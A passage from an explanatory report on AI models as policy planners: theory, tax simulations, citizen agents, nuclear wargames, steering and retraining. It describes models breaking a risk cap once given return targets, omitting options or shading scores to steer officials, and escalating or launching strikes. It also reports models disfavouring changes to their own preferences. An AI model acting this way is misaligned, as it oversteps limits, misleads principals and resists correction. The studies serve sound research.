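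The effect can be large, as the three programmes show. Suppose the scores are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model proposes each programme equally often before training. After training with a jobs weight of 0.3 and λ at 0.05, it proposes B about 68 per cent of the time, C 31 per cent and A 1.5 per cent. An official who asks for twenty drafts has about a one-in-four chance of seeing A. With λ at 0.02, A appears about once in 15,000 drafts. An official who is free to apply any weight may therefore never see the programme that weight favours.

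The theorem's comparison strongly favours picking afterwards, which limits what it shows about real offices. Whoever picks has the complete list, the correct scores and the exact weights, and so can't do worse than any fixed way of answering. Gans calls this design idealised. An official with six drafts and rough forecasts has neither the complete list nor the correct scores. Gans also shows that training an objective into the model improves the average draft when the objective is stable and the reward measures it correctly, and argues that this can be the better option when there is only time for a few drafts.

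A separate theorem in the same paper covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a river will flood a district tomorrow. If a missed flood is nine times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation, the official should evacuate whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A developer could build this ratio into the training, or train the model to give accurate probabilities and let the official set the threshold. Under Gans's assumptions, the second approach is at least as good for every later decision. One of those assumptions is that building in the ratio weakens the model's reward for telling risky days from safe ones. If the model never learns that distinction, the official cannot recover it by changing the threshold. The assumption can fail for common ways of scaling the two harms, so a developer would have to check it.

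People also have to use the probabilities properly. Gans cites a study of radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode them with their own, less accurate judgement. If using a forecast takes enough effort, a model trained to account for how much each kind of error matters can lead to better decisions. Gans suggests that a simpler display, such as a few risk bands, can often save the effort without changing the training. A policy adviser could similarly report the weights at which the best policy changes. In the example, B is best if the weight on jobs is below 0.5, C is best between 0.5 and 0.6, and A is best above 0.6, so an official doesn't need to decide between 0.7 and 0.8.

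### How bias returns through the menu and the scores

Gans's theorem about uncertain objectives takes the list of answers and their scores as given, but in a ministry the model may well have written both.

Suppose the official sets the jobs weight at 0.7 and the model applies it faithfully. If the model leaves A out of the options, the official picks C, by 6.0 to 5.6. If the model lists A but rates its effect on jobs at 7 instead of 8, A's total falls to 5.8 and C still wins. The same happens with any rating below about 7.3. Forecasts of a programme's effect on employment often differ by more than that, so the official would have no particular reason to suspect bias.

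Stating the weight still helped, because by the official's own reckoning C is only 0.5 points worse than A, while B would have been 0.9 points worse. But by the hidden weights, C scores 6.0, compared with 4.5 for A and 6.4 for B. Omitting one option therefore produces about four-fifths of the gain, by the hidden weights, that the model's bias would have produced if the model had chosen the policy itself.

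The list of criteria can have the same effect. If the model scores programmes on jobs and equality but not on rents, the official can't give rents any weight, and may not notice that they are missing.

A model can skew the choice of policy without concealing anything. If it produces redistributive programmes more readily than other kinds, they will fill the list of options it offers. Lee and colleagues found that forecasting errors can also lean in one direction, so a model that scores policies by its actual forecasts could still bias every comparison the same way.

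Wrong scores and missing options need different remedies. The official can check a score against data, or use a conventional economic model for the forecasts, as Yan and colleagues did for Chicago's transport packages. Finding a missing option requires looking beyond the list, so the city could collect proposals from its own staff, outside groups and several models with different leanings before applying the weights.

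### What two tax planners' scores show

The planner in Karten and colleagues' simulated economy cannot misreport what its policies do, because a program measures the results. The workers are language models too. Each has an occupation, an outlook and a skill level. One might be an entrepreneur who resents taxes, another a teacher who supports them. Skill levels are drawn from a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data. Each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, and the program taxes the income and shares the revenue equally among all workers. After 128 rounds, long enough for the workers to settle into new hours, the planner receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare figures and the best tax schedules so far, and then proposes new rates.

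With the seven brackets of the US federal income tax, the planner's final schedule scored 93 per cent higher than the real US rates on the researchers' welfare function. A schedule based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez, who extended the kind of formula used earlier for the top rate to the whole income range, scored 114 per cent higher than the US rates. The Saez schedule also scored higher than the planner's in a simpler economy with three brackets. Neither comparison supports the abstract's claim of gains over Saez solutions.

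Both Saez schedules started from the planner's own solution, so they were not independent alternatives to it. In the seven-bracket case, the team couldn't estimate a single elasticity, so they tried a grid of changes to the rates and kept the best result. Such a search was unlikely to produce a worse schedule than the one it started from, but it does show that better schedules existed near the planner's.

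A gain of 93 per cent also does not mean that people became 93 per cent better off, because the welfare function divides utility by pre-tax income and so can rise when somebody earns less. For example, a worker with a utility of 100 and an income of $50,000 contributes 2 to the total, counting income in thousands. If their income halves and their utility falls to 60, they contribute 2.4. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the reported run, so the planner probably did not raise the total this way. But a ministry that wrote such an objective to help the poor might not realise that it could reward lowering people's incomes.

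A planner can score well on a stated objective and still be biased. In the three-bracket economy, the planner set lower rates than the Saez schedule in every bracket, so people worked more and it redistributed less. The planner may have stopped searching too early or been biased against high taxes, and its score doesn't show which.

Very high scores also leave room for bias. When Karten and colleagues changed the language model in their simulation from Llama to GPT-4o, the result rose from 90 to 98 per cent of the maximum welfare. The earlier formula for the top tax rate illustrates how much policies can differ while falling only 2 per cent short of a maximum. If e is 0.25 and g is zero, so that the only aim is to raise revenue from top earners, the best rate is 73 per cent. But if e stays constant, rates of 65 and 80 per cent each raise about 98 per cent of the maximum revenue, because revenue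 changes little near its peak. Two planners could therefore differ by 15 points on the top rate, a large gap in politics, and get about the same score.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, gave its planner no welfare function. The planner, a Qwen model, received the incomes and wealth of 50 simulated households, along with recent figures for productivity and equality. In the prompt, the researchers told it to set seven tax rates to build the society it considered "best for society" and said that it had total freedom. They then scored the outcome by multiplying equality (roughly one minus the Gini coefficient) by average wealth. After 120 simulated months, the model's tax rates produced a higher score than the US rates, a Saez schedule or no taxes.

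The model set the weights in this experiment. Wang and colleagues attribute its success to flexible rates and to the priority it gave to equality, a priority nobody had requested. Its choices scored well on a measure the researchers had picked separately, perhaps because the prompt displayed the two quantities they multiplied to get it. A researcher who scored average wealth alone might have ranked the four tax systems differently.

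Wang and colleagues also ran the planner on a larger Qwen model and on GPT-4o. The long-run scores were again mostly better than those of the other systems, although GPT-4o's slipped after month 100, and they conclude that the choice of model matters little. But very different societies can have similar scores. An economy with an average wealth of 100 and an equality of 0.78 scores 78, and so does one with an average wealth of 130 and an equality of 0.60. A swap test should therefore also compare the tax rates and who pays them.

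A better experiment would give one planner several welfare functions in turn and record whether it sets rates above or below the optimum for each. A planner that sets rates too low under both an egalitarian objective and one that favours growth errs in a consistent direction that the objectives can't explain. Repeating the test with a second planner, trained to lean the other way, would show whether preferences or poor search caused the error.

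### Officials, citizens and simulated citizens

Elected officials are the obvious choice to set the weights in the objective, since voters can remove them. But officials seldom state weights, partly because two parties can agree on a budget without agreeing on how much unemployment a point of inflation is worth, and partly because opponents can attack a published number. A ministry could start from the weights implied by its past decisions, as Bastani and Lundberg estimated them for Swedish taxes, and change the ones it no longer accepts. It may also want to revise its weights after seeing which policy they select, which is reasonable if it isn't just reacting to favourable wording in the model's descriptions of the alternatives.

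Asking citizens raises the problem of combining their answers. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people help divide budgets for AI safety in three ways. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves and liked the single model least. Having an agent speak for them closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and speaking for themselves, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. These results measure people's opinions of the process, which can feel fair even if it gives some participants too little influence.

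Before involving real people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 budget discussions between agents representing simulated citizens. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what a citizen had asked for. If a citizen wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent but the final budget has four equal shares, the match is 80 per cent, because a fifth of the money is allocated differently. Citizens got a closer match if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large had less than the others. In a real consultation, a citizen's influence could therefore depend on which company's model represented them.

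Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the group budget in all of these discussions. If it preferred some kinds of spending, it could have shifted every budget in the same direction, and comparing one agent's influence with another's would not reveal that. A city could avoid the problem by averaging the citizens' own budgets. The weights would then come directly from the citizens, but nobody would change their mind through discussion, and people could gain by exaggerating. In the agents' discussions, exaggerating demands gained less influence than giving honest numbers.

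The form of the question also affects whether a consultation reveals disagreement. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents drafted a written policy statement. The agents agreed at the earliest round the rules allowed, and the simulated citizens were readily satisfied. Disagreement persisted only when the agents had to divide a fixed sum. A statement that everybody accepts probably leaves the difficult trade-offs to whoever applies it, and if a language model applies it, the consultation has provided no weights for making those trade-offs.

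Weights chosen by vote reflect what the majority wants. In a version of Karten and colleagues' economy with elections, two of three workers repeatedly elected each other as planner, and the third worker's utility was about a quarter lower. Language models played all three workers, but the result doesn't depend on that, and a majority of real people could do the same.

Simulated citizens are cheaper than real ones and always available, but an objective built from their answers may contain the preferences of the underlying model. In Yan and colleagues' simulated Chicago referendum, for instance, the winning sales tax depended on which model played the voters.

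*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's votes depend on what it is asked to judge about each person. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies for 100 imaginary Americans and asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, to vote on policy proposals on their behalf. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it judged what would be good for that person. It rated the short-term and long-term benefits of a yes and a no vote from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the ratings using weights they had set. For example, a carbon limit might be rated 40 for the short term and 80 for the long term, and rejecting it 60 and 50. With equal weights, the vote is yes, by 60 to 55. If the short term counts for 80 per cent, the vote is no, by 58 to 48.

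On contested questions, such as immigration or universal healthcare, trustees that put most weight on the long term moved towards each model's default, the answer it gave when it spoke for nobody. GPT-4o agreed with its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee, and Claude Sonnet's agreement rose from 57 to 72 per cent. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Most of the movement came from imaginary Republicans and people on low incomes. Republicans' votes on contested questions matched the models' defaults 19 per cent of the time under delegates and 62 per cent under trustees, while the match for Democrats fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent.

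This resembles the problem with the employment programmes. People set the weights on the short and the long term, but the model supplied the scores, and the results moved towards the model's own position. This doesn't prove bias, because universal healthcare may be in the interest of a poor voter who opposes it, and a good trustee would then vote against that person's wishes. Because the voters are imaginary, there is no way to check whether the policy is in their interest.

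Fulay and colleagues also tested the models on five subjects on which experts largely agree, including vaccination, fluoride in drinking water and the safety of genetically modified food. Three of the four models moved towards the experts' position when they acted as trustees. Average support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. GPT-4o-mini was the exception. Most of its voters opposed higher tariffs when it acted as a delegate, but almost all supported them when it acted as a trustee. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to estimate benefits reliably.

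The improvement on those subjects is hard to interpret because every model's default already matched the experts on all five. A trustee would have moved in the same direction whether it followed the evidence or its own default. To tell which it followed, researchers would need a model whose default contradicts the experts, perhaps a copy trained to oppose free trade. If its trustee votes still moved towards free trade, the judgement about long-term interests would be adding something beyond the default.

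A city that wants to use simulated citizens can test delegates by asking a sample of real residents how they would vote and comparing the answers. A survey can't test a trustee's estimate of how a pension or a carbon limit will affect somebody 25 years from now. But once the city has surveyed enough residents to trust its delegates, it could take the weights directly from the survey.

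## Changing the model's preferences by instruction, steering or retraining

The model supplies whatever a stated objective doesn't cover, often including the options and the forecasts, so a principal can also try to change the model's own tendencies. The simplest way is to add an instruction to the prompt. Activation steering and retraining intervene in the model itself. All three change V but not the permitted set.

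### How models share out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 models share out work when equal treatment lowers output, and whether instructions change the result. In their simulation, a model assigns tasks to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of very unequal ability. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that draw on several texts. Receiving a task counts as a benefit, as a job does for a person. Each of the 63 cases contains 50 tasks but runs for about 100 rounds, because the model has to reassign a task when a recipient fails. They grouped the tasks so that the same recipients stay strongest throughout a case. In every round, the model can choose a strong recipient, which will probably solve the task, or a weak one that has had little work.

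Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient gets. It equals 1 if everyone gets the same number and is close to 0 if one recipient gets them all. Efficiency is the return on cost, meaning the number of solved tasks divided by the cost of all attempts, which rises with the length of the recipients' answers. The overall score multiplies the two:

score = (1 − Gini) × return on cost

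Shi and colleagues also ran fixed rules that need no language model to make the choice. The table compares three of them with the best and worst models. (The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns, probably because they are averages over many cases.)

| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.46 |
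| Rule: whoever has the best returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.13 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 17.97 |

All 20 models shared the work less equally than random assignment did, with fairness between 0.42 and 0.64. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly prefer total output to equal shares, which they call a utilitarian orientation.

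Some of the inequality looks more like misjudgement than a preference for unequal outcomes. A model that cared only about output could have reached an efficiency of about 122 by following the returns rule, but none got past 70. Compared with random assignment, GPT-5 lost half the equality and gained less than a third in efficiency. One likely reason is that each model started with a public chatbot rating for every recipient. Shi and colleagues found that leading chatbots such as GPT-5 relied more on these ratings than DeepSeek-V3 did, and kept giving work to highly rated recipients whose results were mediocre. The models also saw only the three latest rounds, which may have made the mediocre results harder to notice.

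The simple rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks beat every model, and random assignment beat 15 of the 20. But these rankings depend on the benchmark's formula, which reflects its designers' value judgement about how to weigh efficiency against fairness. The formula multiplies the two measures, so doubling efficiency makes up for halving fairness. Someone else could reasonably choose a different trade-off. If the formula squared fairness before multiplying, random assignment would beat all 20 models, going by their average figures. If it squared efficiency instead, the returns rule would win easily.

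### Persuading the models to be fairer

Shi and colleagues tried limiting the length of the models' answers. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. A length limit has nothing to do with equality, so an agency that imposed one just to save money might change the model's priorities without meaning to.

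They also added one of four messages to the instructions of ten models, the five best and the five worst. The first message offered rewards for equal distribution, the second threatened penalties for inequality, the third gave evidence and appealed to social norms, and the fourth described fairness as a value in itself. The rewards and penalties messages each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, but lowered efficiency by about 7 and 6 points respectively. The appeals to norms and to intrinsic value raised fairness by only 0.03 and 0.02. No message made any model as fair as random assignment.

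None of the four messages narrowed the range of fairness among the ten models either. Without a message, fairness ranged from 0.42 to 0.64. Under the threat of penalties it ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, because Kimi K2, already the fairest, rose by 0.12 and o3 by only 0.02. A ministry that sends the same plea for fairness to two suppliers' models could therefore get results that differ more than before. The messages did not specify how much efficiency to give up for fairness, and each model made that trade-off differently.

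### Asking for neutrality

Instructing a model to be neutral is meant to remove a political lean without naming anything to replace it. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, people found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. On the death penalty, for example, an Alibaba model had argued for abolition, while a Google model with the neutral prompt gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that American states disagree.

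This is useful in an adviser, whose reader can weigh the arguments. It helps much less with a planner, which has to return a tax rate or a shutdown level and can't present both sides. The study also measured how people perceived a text, and a model could write a more balanced discussion of pensions while still proposing the same budget.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of geopolitical bias, included a small check in which a Qwen and a Mistral model chose between answers with and without a preface acknowledging valid perspectives on both sides. The preface changed the measured bias by at most 0.3 in log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into one of about 57 to 43. A direct instruction to be neutral might have had a larger effect.

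Hall himself says that neutrality doesn't solve every problem. People may see a correct answer as biased, and a model that always presents both sides may support the status quo. The raters also had an American idea of the political centre, so a panel in another country could have rated the same answers differently.

### Restraint in simulated crises

Crisis simulations are a more direct test because they record what the model does. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) took an existing wargame in which language models had tended to escalate and tried to reduce the escalation by adding a few words. Mistral-7B, a small open model, played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, each with an escalation score between −2 and 60. The average score was 6.37.

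Elbaum and Panter then added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. A summary of research on how conflicts escalate lowered the average score by 8 per cent. Telling the model to write down a strategy for meeting its goals without provoking unwanted reactions lowered it by 28 per cent. Telling it to write down strategies for de-escalation lowered it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Information about escalation did much less than an instruction that named the desired result, whereas in the epidemic simulation one explanatory paragraph cut infections by about a third. Mistral-7B may have already had the relevant knowledge, or may have been too weak to use a dense summary of research.

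Setting the randomness of the model's word choice close to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, almost as much as the best instruction. The scoring scale may explain part of this drop. Peace talks subtract at most 2 points and a nuclear attack adds 60, so a model that occasionally picks a violent action by chance will look aggressive on average. Some of the original tendency to escalate may therefore have been noise.

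Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin for such a broad claim, since they tested one small model ten times per condition. All the nations ran on the same model with the same added text, so no calm nation had to face an aggressive one. The simulation did not measure whether nations achieved their own goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand could score very well.

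Experiments on newer models show that a prompt can also push them towards escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute between allies over Greenland using eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight were more likely to escalate when the prompt contained language that primed them for coercion. However, the study counted economic pressure and hostile rhetoric as escalation, as well as military moves.

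*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about 380,000 questions on nuclear policy. In crises, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. This share rose in three of the eight models when one added sentence described a threat to the state's survival and another mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the same crisis prompt was repeated five times with the options in random order, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. A calmer answer in a single trial is therefore weak evidence that an agency's instruction has worked.

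A deadline can affect a model's behaviour more than a plea for restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one, because the prospect of losing by a fixed date made it far more aggressive. No model ever gave in or withdrew. The models chose nuclear signalling in 95% of the simulated crises (King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). The British defence institute RUSI argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that these abstract games offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. But they do show that a fact about the situation can change a model's behaviour as much as an instruction about values.

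*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that telling a model which language to reason in can greatly change its decisions, even though the instruction has no policy content. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed nation in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version their side was already winning, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of 30 runs when told to reason in English, but in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English. Five of the other models launched in most runs in every language tested.

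The prompt in this experiment told the models that their leaders expected to win, and a strike guaranteed victory. Launching therefore followed the stated objective. Restraint was the built-in bias, by the definition used for policy planners, because it came from a value that nobody had given the models. In a version where the model's side was losing, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of English runs and 43 per cent of Japanese ones, and its Japanese reasoning often openly accepted defeat. Most people would probably want to keep this bias towards restraint. A principal who wants to remove a model's unrequested values should first check which of them make up for gaps in the principal's own instructions.

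### Rules under rising targets

An instruction may also become less effective over time. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models economic jobs, such as managing investments and setting wages, and recorded whether their actions broke rules that applied to the job. The overall violation rate ranged from 8.5 per cent for GLM-5 to 40.6 per cent for a small Qwen model. Some agents followed the rules at first but began to break them as their performance targets rose over 30 simulated periods.

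One of their tests capped how much of a risky asset an investment manager could hold. None of the eight models exceeded the cap when a user explicitly asked them to. When given only a target for returns, two models exceeded the cap in more than 90 per cent of their actions and two more did so in over 30 per cent. A request to break a rule may remind the model of the rule, whereas a target draws its attention elsewhere.

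The same thing could happen to an instruction meant to counter a policy bias. Suppose a city tells its budget planner not to neglect pensioners, checks the first few budgets and is satisfied. If the city then demands larger savings every quarter, the planner may start to cut pensions again. The city would need to keep testing the planner under the real savings targets, or have software reject budgets that break the rule.

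### How activation steering works

An instruction can change much more than the user intended, because its effect depends on how the model interprets the text. Activation steering is meant to be more selective, by changing the internal pattern that corresponds to one concept.

A language model represents each word or part of a word in a text as a list of a few thousand numbers, which its successive layers update. The model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number contributes to many concepts and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that separates these overlapping concepts. Researchers run a large amount of text through the unchanged model and record the lists at one layer. They then train the second network to expand each list into a much longer one and to reconstruct the original from it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction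 and penalises activity in the longer list, so that only a few of its entries are active for any given text. The entries are called features, and many respond to a recognisable subject, such as inflation or cooking.

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used an existing autoencoder with 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. To find the features relevant to economics, they had a language model write texts on 46 economic topics and kept the 7,278 features that responded most strongly and selectively to a single topic.

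Each feature also has a direction, which is the pattern the autoencoder adds to the model's original list when that feature is active. To strengthen a concept, the researcher adds a multiple of its direction while the model is running:

new state = old state + α × direction

Suppose the list had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 4, and the direction for caution were 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Setting α to 2 changes the state to 3, −1 and 3, while setting it to 4 gives 4, −1 and 2. The model then continues its computation from the new state. A negative α weakens the concept, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

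### Prompts and steering in a finance experiment

Chen and colleagues compared instruction with steering on a choice between a fund that tracks the American stock market and US government bonds. In one condition, they told Gemma to be more risk-averse by a set percentage, such as 10, 20 or 30. In the other, they left the prompt alone and gradually strengthened a feature for risk aversion. Both methods moved the model towards bonds. Steering did so smoothly, but instructions made the probabilities jump, and asking for slightly more caution could have no effect or a very large one. GPT-5.5 showed similar jumps when given such instructions, so Gemma's small size is probably not the only cause.

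Telling the model to be 100 per cent more risk-averse also activated other concepts. Risk aversion changed most, but the largest unintended change was about half as big. Steering produced much smaller side effects. However, this part of the comparison is biased towards steering, because the same set of features is used both to steer the model and to measure the side effects.

A behavioural test gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues offered the model two projects with the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion is irrelevant here, so the model should always choose the first. The steered model did so at every strength they tried. When they instead instructed the model to avoid risk, it eventually switched to the $7 million project as they strengthened the instruction. The instructed model could also give the wrong answer to a question about how bond prices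 respond to interest rates, which the steered model still answered correctly.

A similar problem could affect an AI policy planner. A ministry that instructs its model to give more weight to inflation might also make it worse at comparing two budgets, and then blame the resulting bad choice on the model's values. The damage would be hard to detect because real policy choices rarely have a correct answer to check against. However, two questions with obvious answers are a narrow test of whether this happens.

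A feature's name can also be misleading. The feature that Chen and colleagues used for risk aversion has the public label "avoidance and caution in various contexts". Strengthening it in a planner that decides on business closures could make the planner more cautious about infection or about restricting people's lives, and we can't tell which from the label.

Steering can change a model's forecasts as well as its preferences. Gemma predicted that a housing crisis would raise the interest rate on short-term government debt, because it did not account for the central bank's likely response. Chen and colleagues strengthened a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to support the economy, and the model then predicted a fall. This corrected the forecast, but they already knew the right answer when they chose the feature. An official could use the same technique to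 make a favoured policy look better than it is.

Asking the model what influenced it is not a reliable check. Chen and colleagues had the model rate how important each topic was to its economic forecasts, then compared the ratings with the features that had driven the forecasts. The ratings matched those features only partly, and for several forecasts they had no significant relationship.

### Steering political opinions

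Several groups have applied steering to political opinions. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) and *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) start from pairs of opposed political statements instead of an autoencoder. They record the model's internal activity for each statement, find the direction that best separates the two sides, and use it to shift the model's answers. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) altered the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words in a text to one another. This moved the models' answers towards a chosen ideology in several languages, even when the researchers reworded the prompts.

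These experiments show that steering can change what a model says about politics, but not yet that it changes the policies the model favours. *Steering Towards Fairness* and *Bias Beyond Borders* both rely on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about economic and social views. In the Swiss tests, a model's answers to a questionnaire did not predict how it voted on actual laws, so a model steered to the centre on a questionnaire may still favour one side when it votes on laws. *Bias Beyond Borders* also checks whether steering makes the answers worse, but its measure covers length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so a fluent answer that recommends a badly designed tax would pass.

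Steering also requires access to the model's internal state. A ministry can have that access if it runs an open model, but if it uses a commercial service it usually has to rely on the supplier.

### Retraining towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured a model's preferences and then trained it to have different ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" or the introduction of a national carbon tax. They showed a model two of these at a time and told it to answer only A or B to indicate which it would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would cancel out.

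To turn the answers into numbers, they assumed that each outcome has an average value to the model, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If a carbon tax has an average value of 1.0, a cut in income tax has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18, the model picks the carbon tax about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the answers. If no set of values fits well, the model's choices don't follow a consistent ranking.

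The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models had similar, left-of-centre preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, though a built-in bias requires only a stable pattern of preferences.

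Mazeika and colleagues then retrained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used census data to create profiles of American citizens and had a language model answer the A-or-B questions as each of them. They then trained Llama to match the share of simulated citizens who preferred each option. On test questions, its agreement with the majority of the simulated citizens rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They also report visibly less political bias on the policy proposals.

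The retraining may have changed Llama's decisions less than its answers to A-or-B questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked whether the model named the option it had ranked highest. Llama did so 36.6 per cent of the time before retraining and 30.0 per cent afterwards. They say that retraining mostly preserved the model's use of its preferences, but changing the ranking gives only weak control over what a model writes if it follows that ranking in fewer than four out of ten open answers. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, so retraining could affect their answers more, although this experiment didn't test that.

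### What forced choices can miss

Some researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable views. Jensen and colleagues cite studies in which models' survey answers changed with the wording or format, and moved towards random choice when the order of the options varied. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order, but this addresses only part of the criticism. The budget experiments raise another problem, because a model that consistently prefers A to B may still divide money between them according to how a list is laid out. A convincing test would have the retrained model set a budget or a tax schedule and check whether its decisions reflect the assembly's preferences.

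Later work supports the idea that further training can change preferences a lot. *It's the humans, not the data* compared Qwen and Mistral models before and after post-training. The measured geopolitical bias moved by more than 3 in log-odds in Qwen and by more than 2 in Mistral, in opposite directions. Even the smaller shift would turn a 50-50 choice into about 90-10, a far larger change than the neutral preface achieved. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that large models' preferences resemble each other because the models share pretraining data. Each explanation could be right for different preferences. In Lee and colleagues' two Qwen models, both pretraining and post-training seem to have added to the gap in economic forecasts.

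Larger models also rated future changes to their own preferences more negatively, especially when the changes were large. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist retraining. The finding is still a reason to test a retrained model on the decisions it will make, in wording that differs from the training questions.

### Whose values replace the old ones

When a model's preferences are changed by instruction, whoever writes the prompt chooses the new values. That can be the principal, and if the prompt is published, anyone can read it and object. In the Stanford experiment, the public made part of the judgement, because an answer counted as neutral if people saw it as neutral. In practice, a prompt often has several authors. A supplier may put its own instructions before the ministry's, and an official may add a sentence about an urgent threat without realising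 how much it changes the answer.

Steering leaves the choice of preferences to whoever picks the feature and its strength. *Bias Beyond Borders* counts any movement towards zero on its questionnaire as an improvement, which makes the middle of the questionnaire the goal, though no electorate chose it. A government could publish the feature and its strength, but citizens would find "feature 111712 at minus 20" much harder to judge than a sentence about pensions.

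No citizens took part in the citizens' assembly that Llama was retrained towards, so the method is less democratic than it sounds. Llama learned a language model's guesses about what Americans with certain census profiles would prefer. The delegate and trustee experiment showed that simulated voters can drift towards the views of the model that simulates them, so the retraining may replace one model's bias with another's. A real assembly could supply the answers instead, but it would cost more. Its members would also have to see the trade-offs in the policies the planner will handle, because their views on 500 general outcomes don't determine how to divide a particular budget.

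The same training could as easily move a model towards the governing party's programme, and nobody could tell by inspecting the model's weights. As a partial check, an independent body could ask the model forced-choice questions before and after retraining and publish which preferences had changed. It could also take two copies of a model that researchers had trained towards opposite policies, retrain both towards the same assembly's preferences, and give each the same budget to divide. If their allocations still differed in the old directions, the original preferences would have survived the retraining.

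## Limiting which policies the planner may choose

Because retraining can leave old preferences in place, a principal may prefer to keep the model's ranking, V, and shrink the set of permitted policies, S. Governments already constrain human officials this way. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and the maximum tariffs that countries accept in trade agreements. A principal could give an AI planner a budget ceiling, a minimum share of residents that a health programme must cover, bounds on a tax rate, or a fixed menu of policies approved by a legislature.

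A limit on how far a policy may move in each period only slows a biased planner down. Suppose the top tax rate is 42.5 per cent, the planner prefers 73 per cent, and the rate may rise by at most 5 percentage points a year. The planner reaches its preferred rate in the seventh year. The limit gives the ministry more time to notice the trend, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the rate.

### Stated and enforced limits

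A principal can write a limit into the prompt, or have a program outside the model check each policy before it takes effect. A limit in the prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it, and two of the models that Ling and colleagues tested mostly ignored a cap on a risky asset once they were given a target for returns. A program that blocked every purchase above the cap would have enforced it without changing either model.

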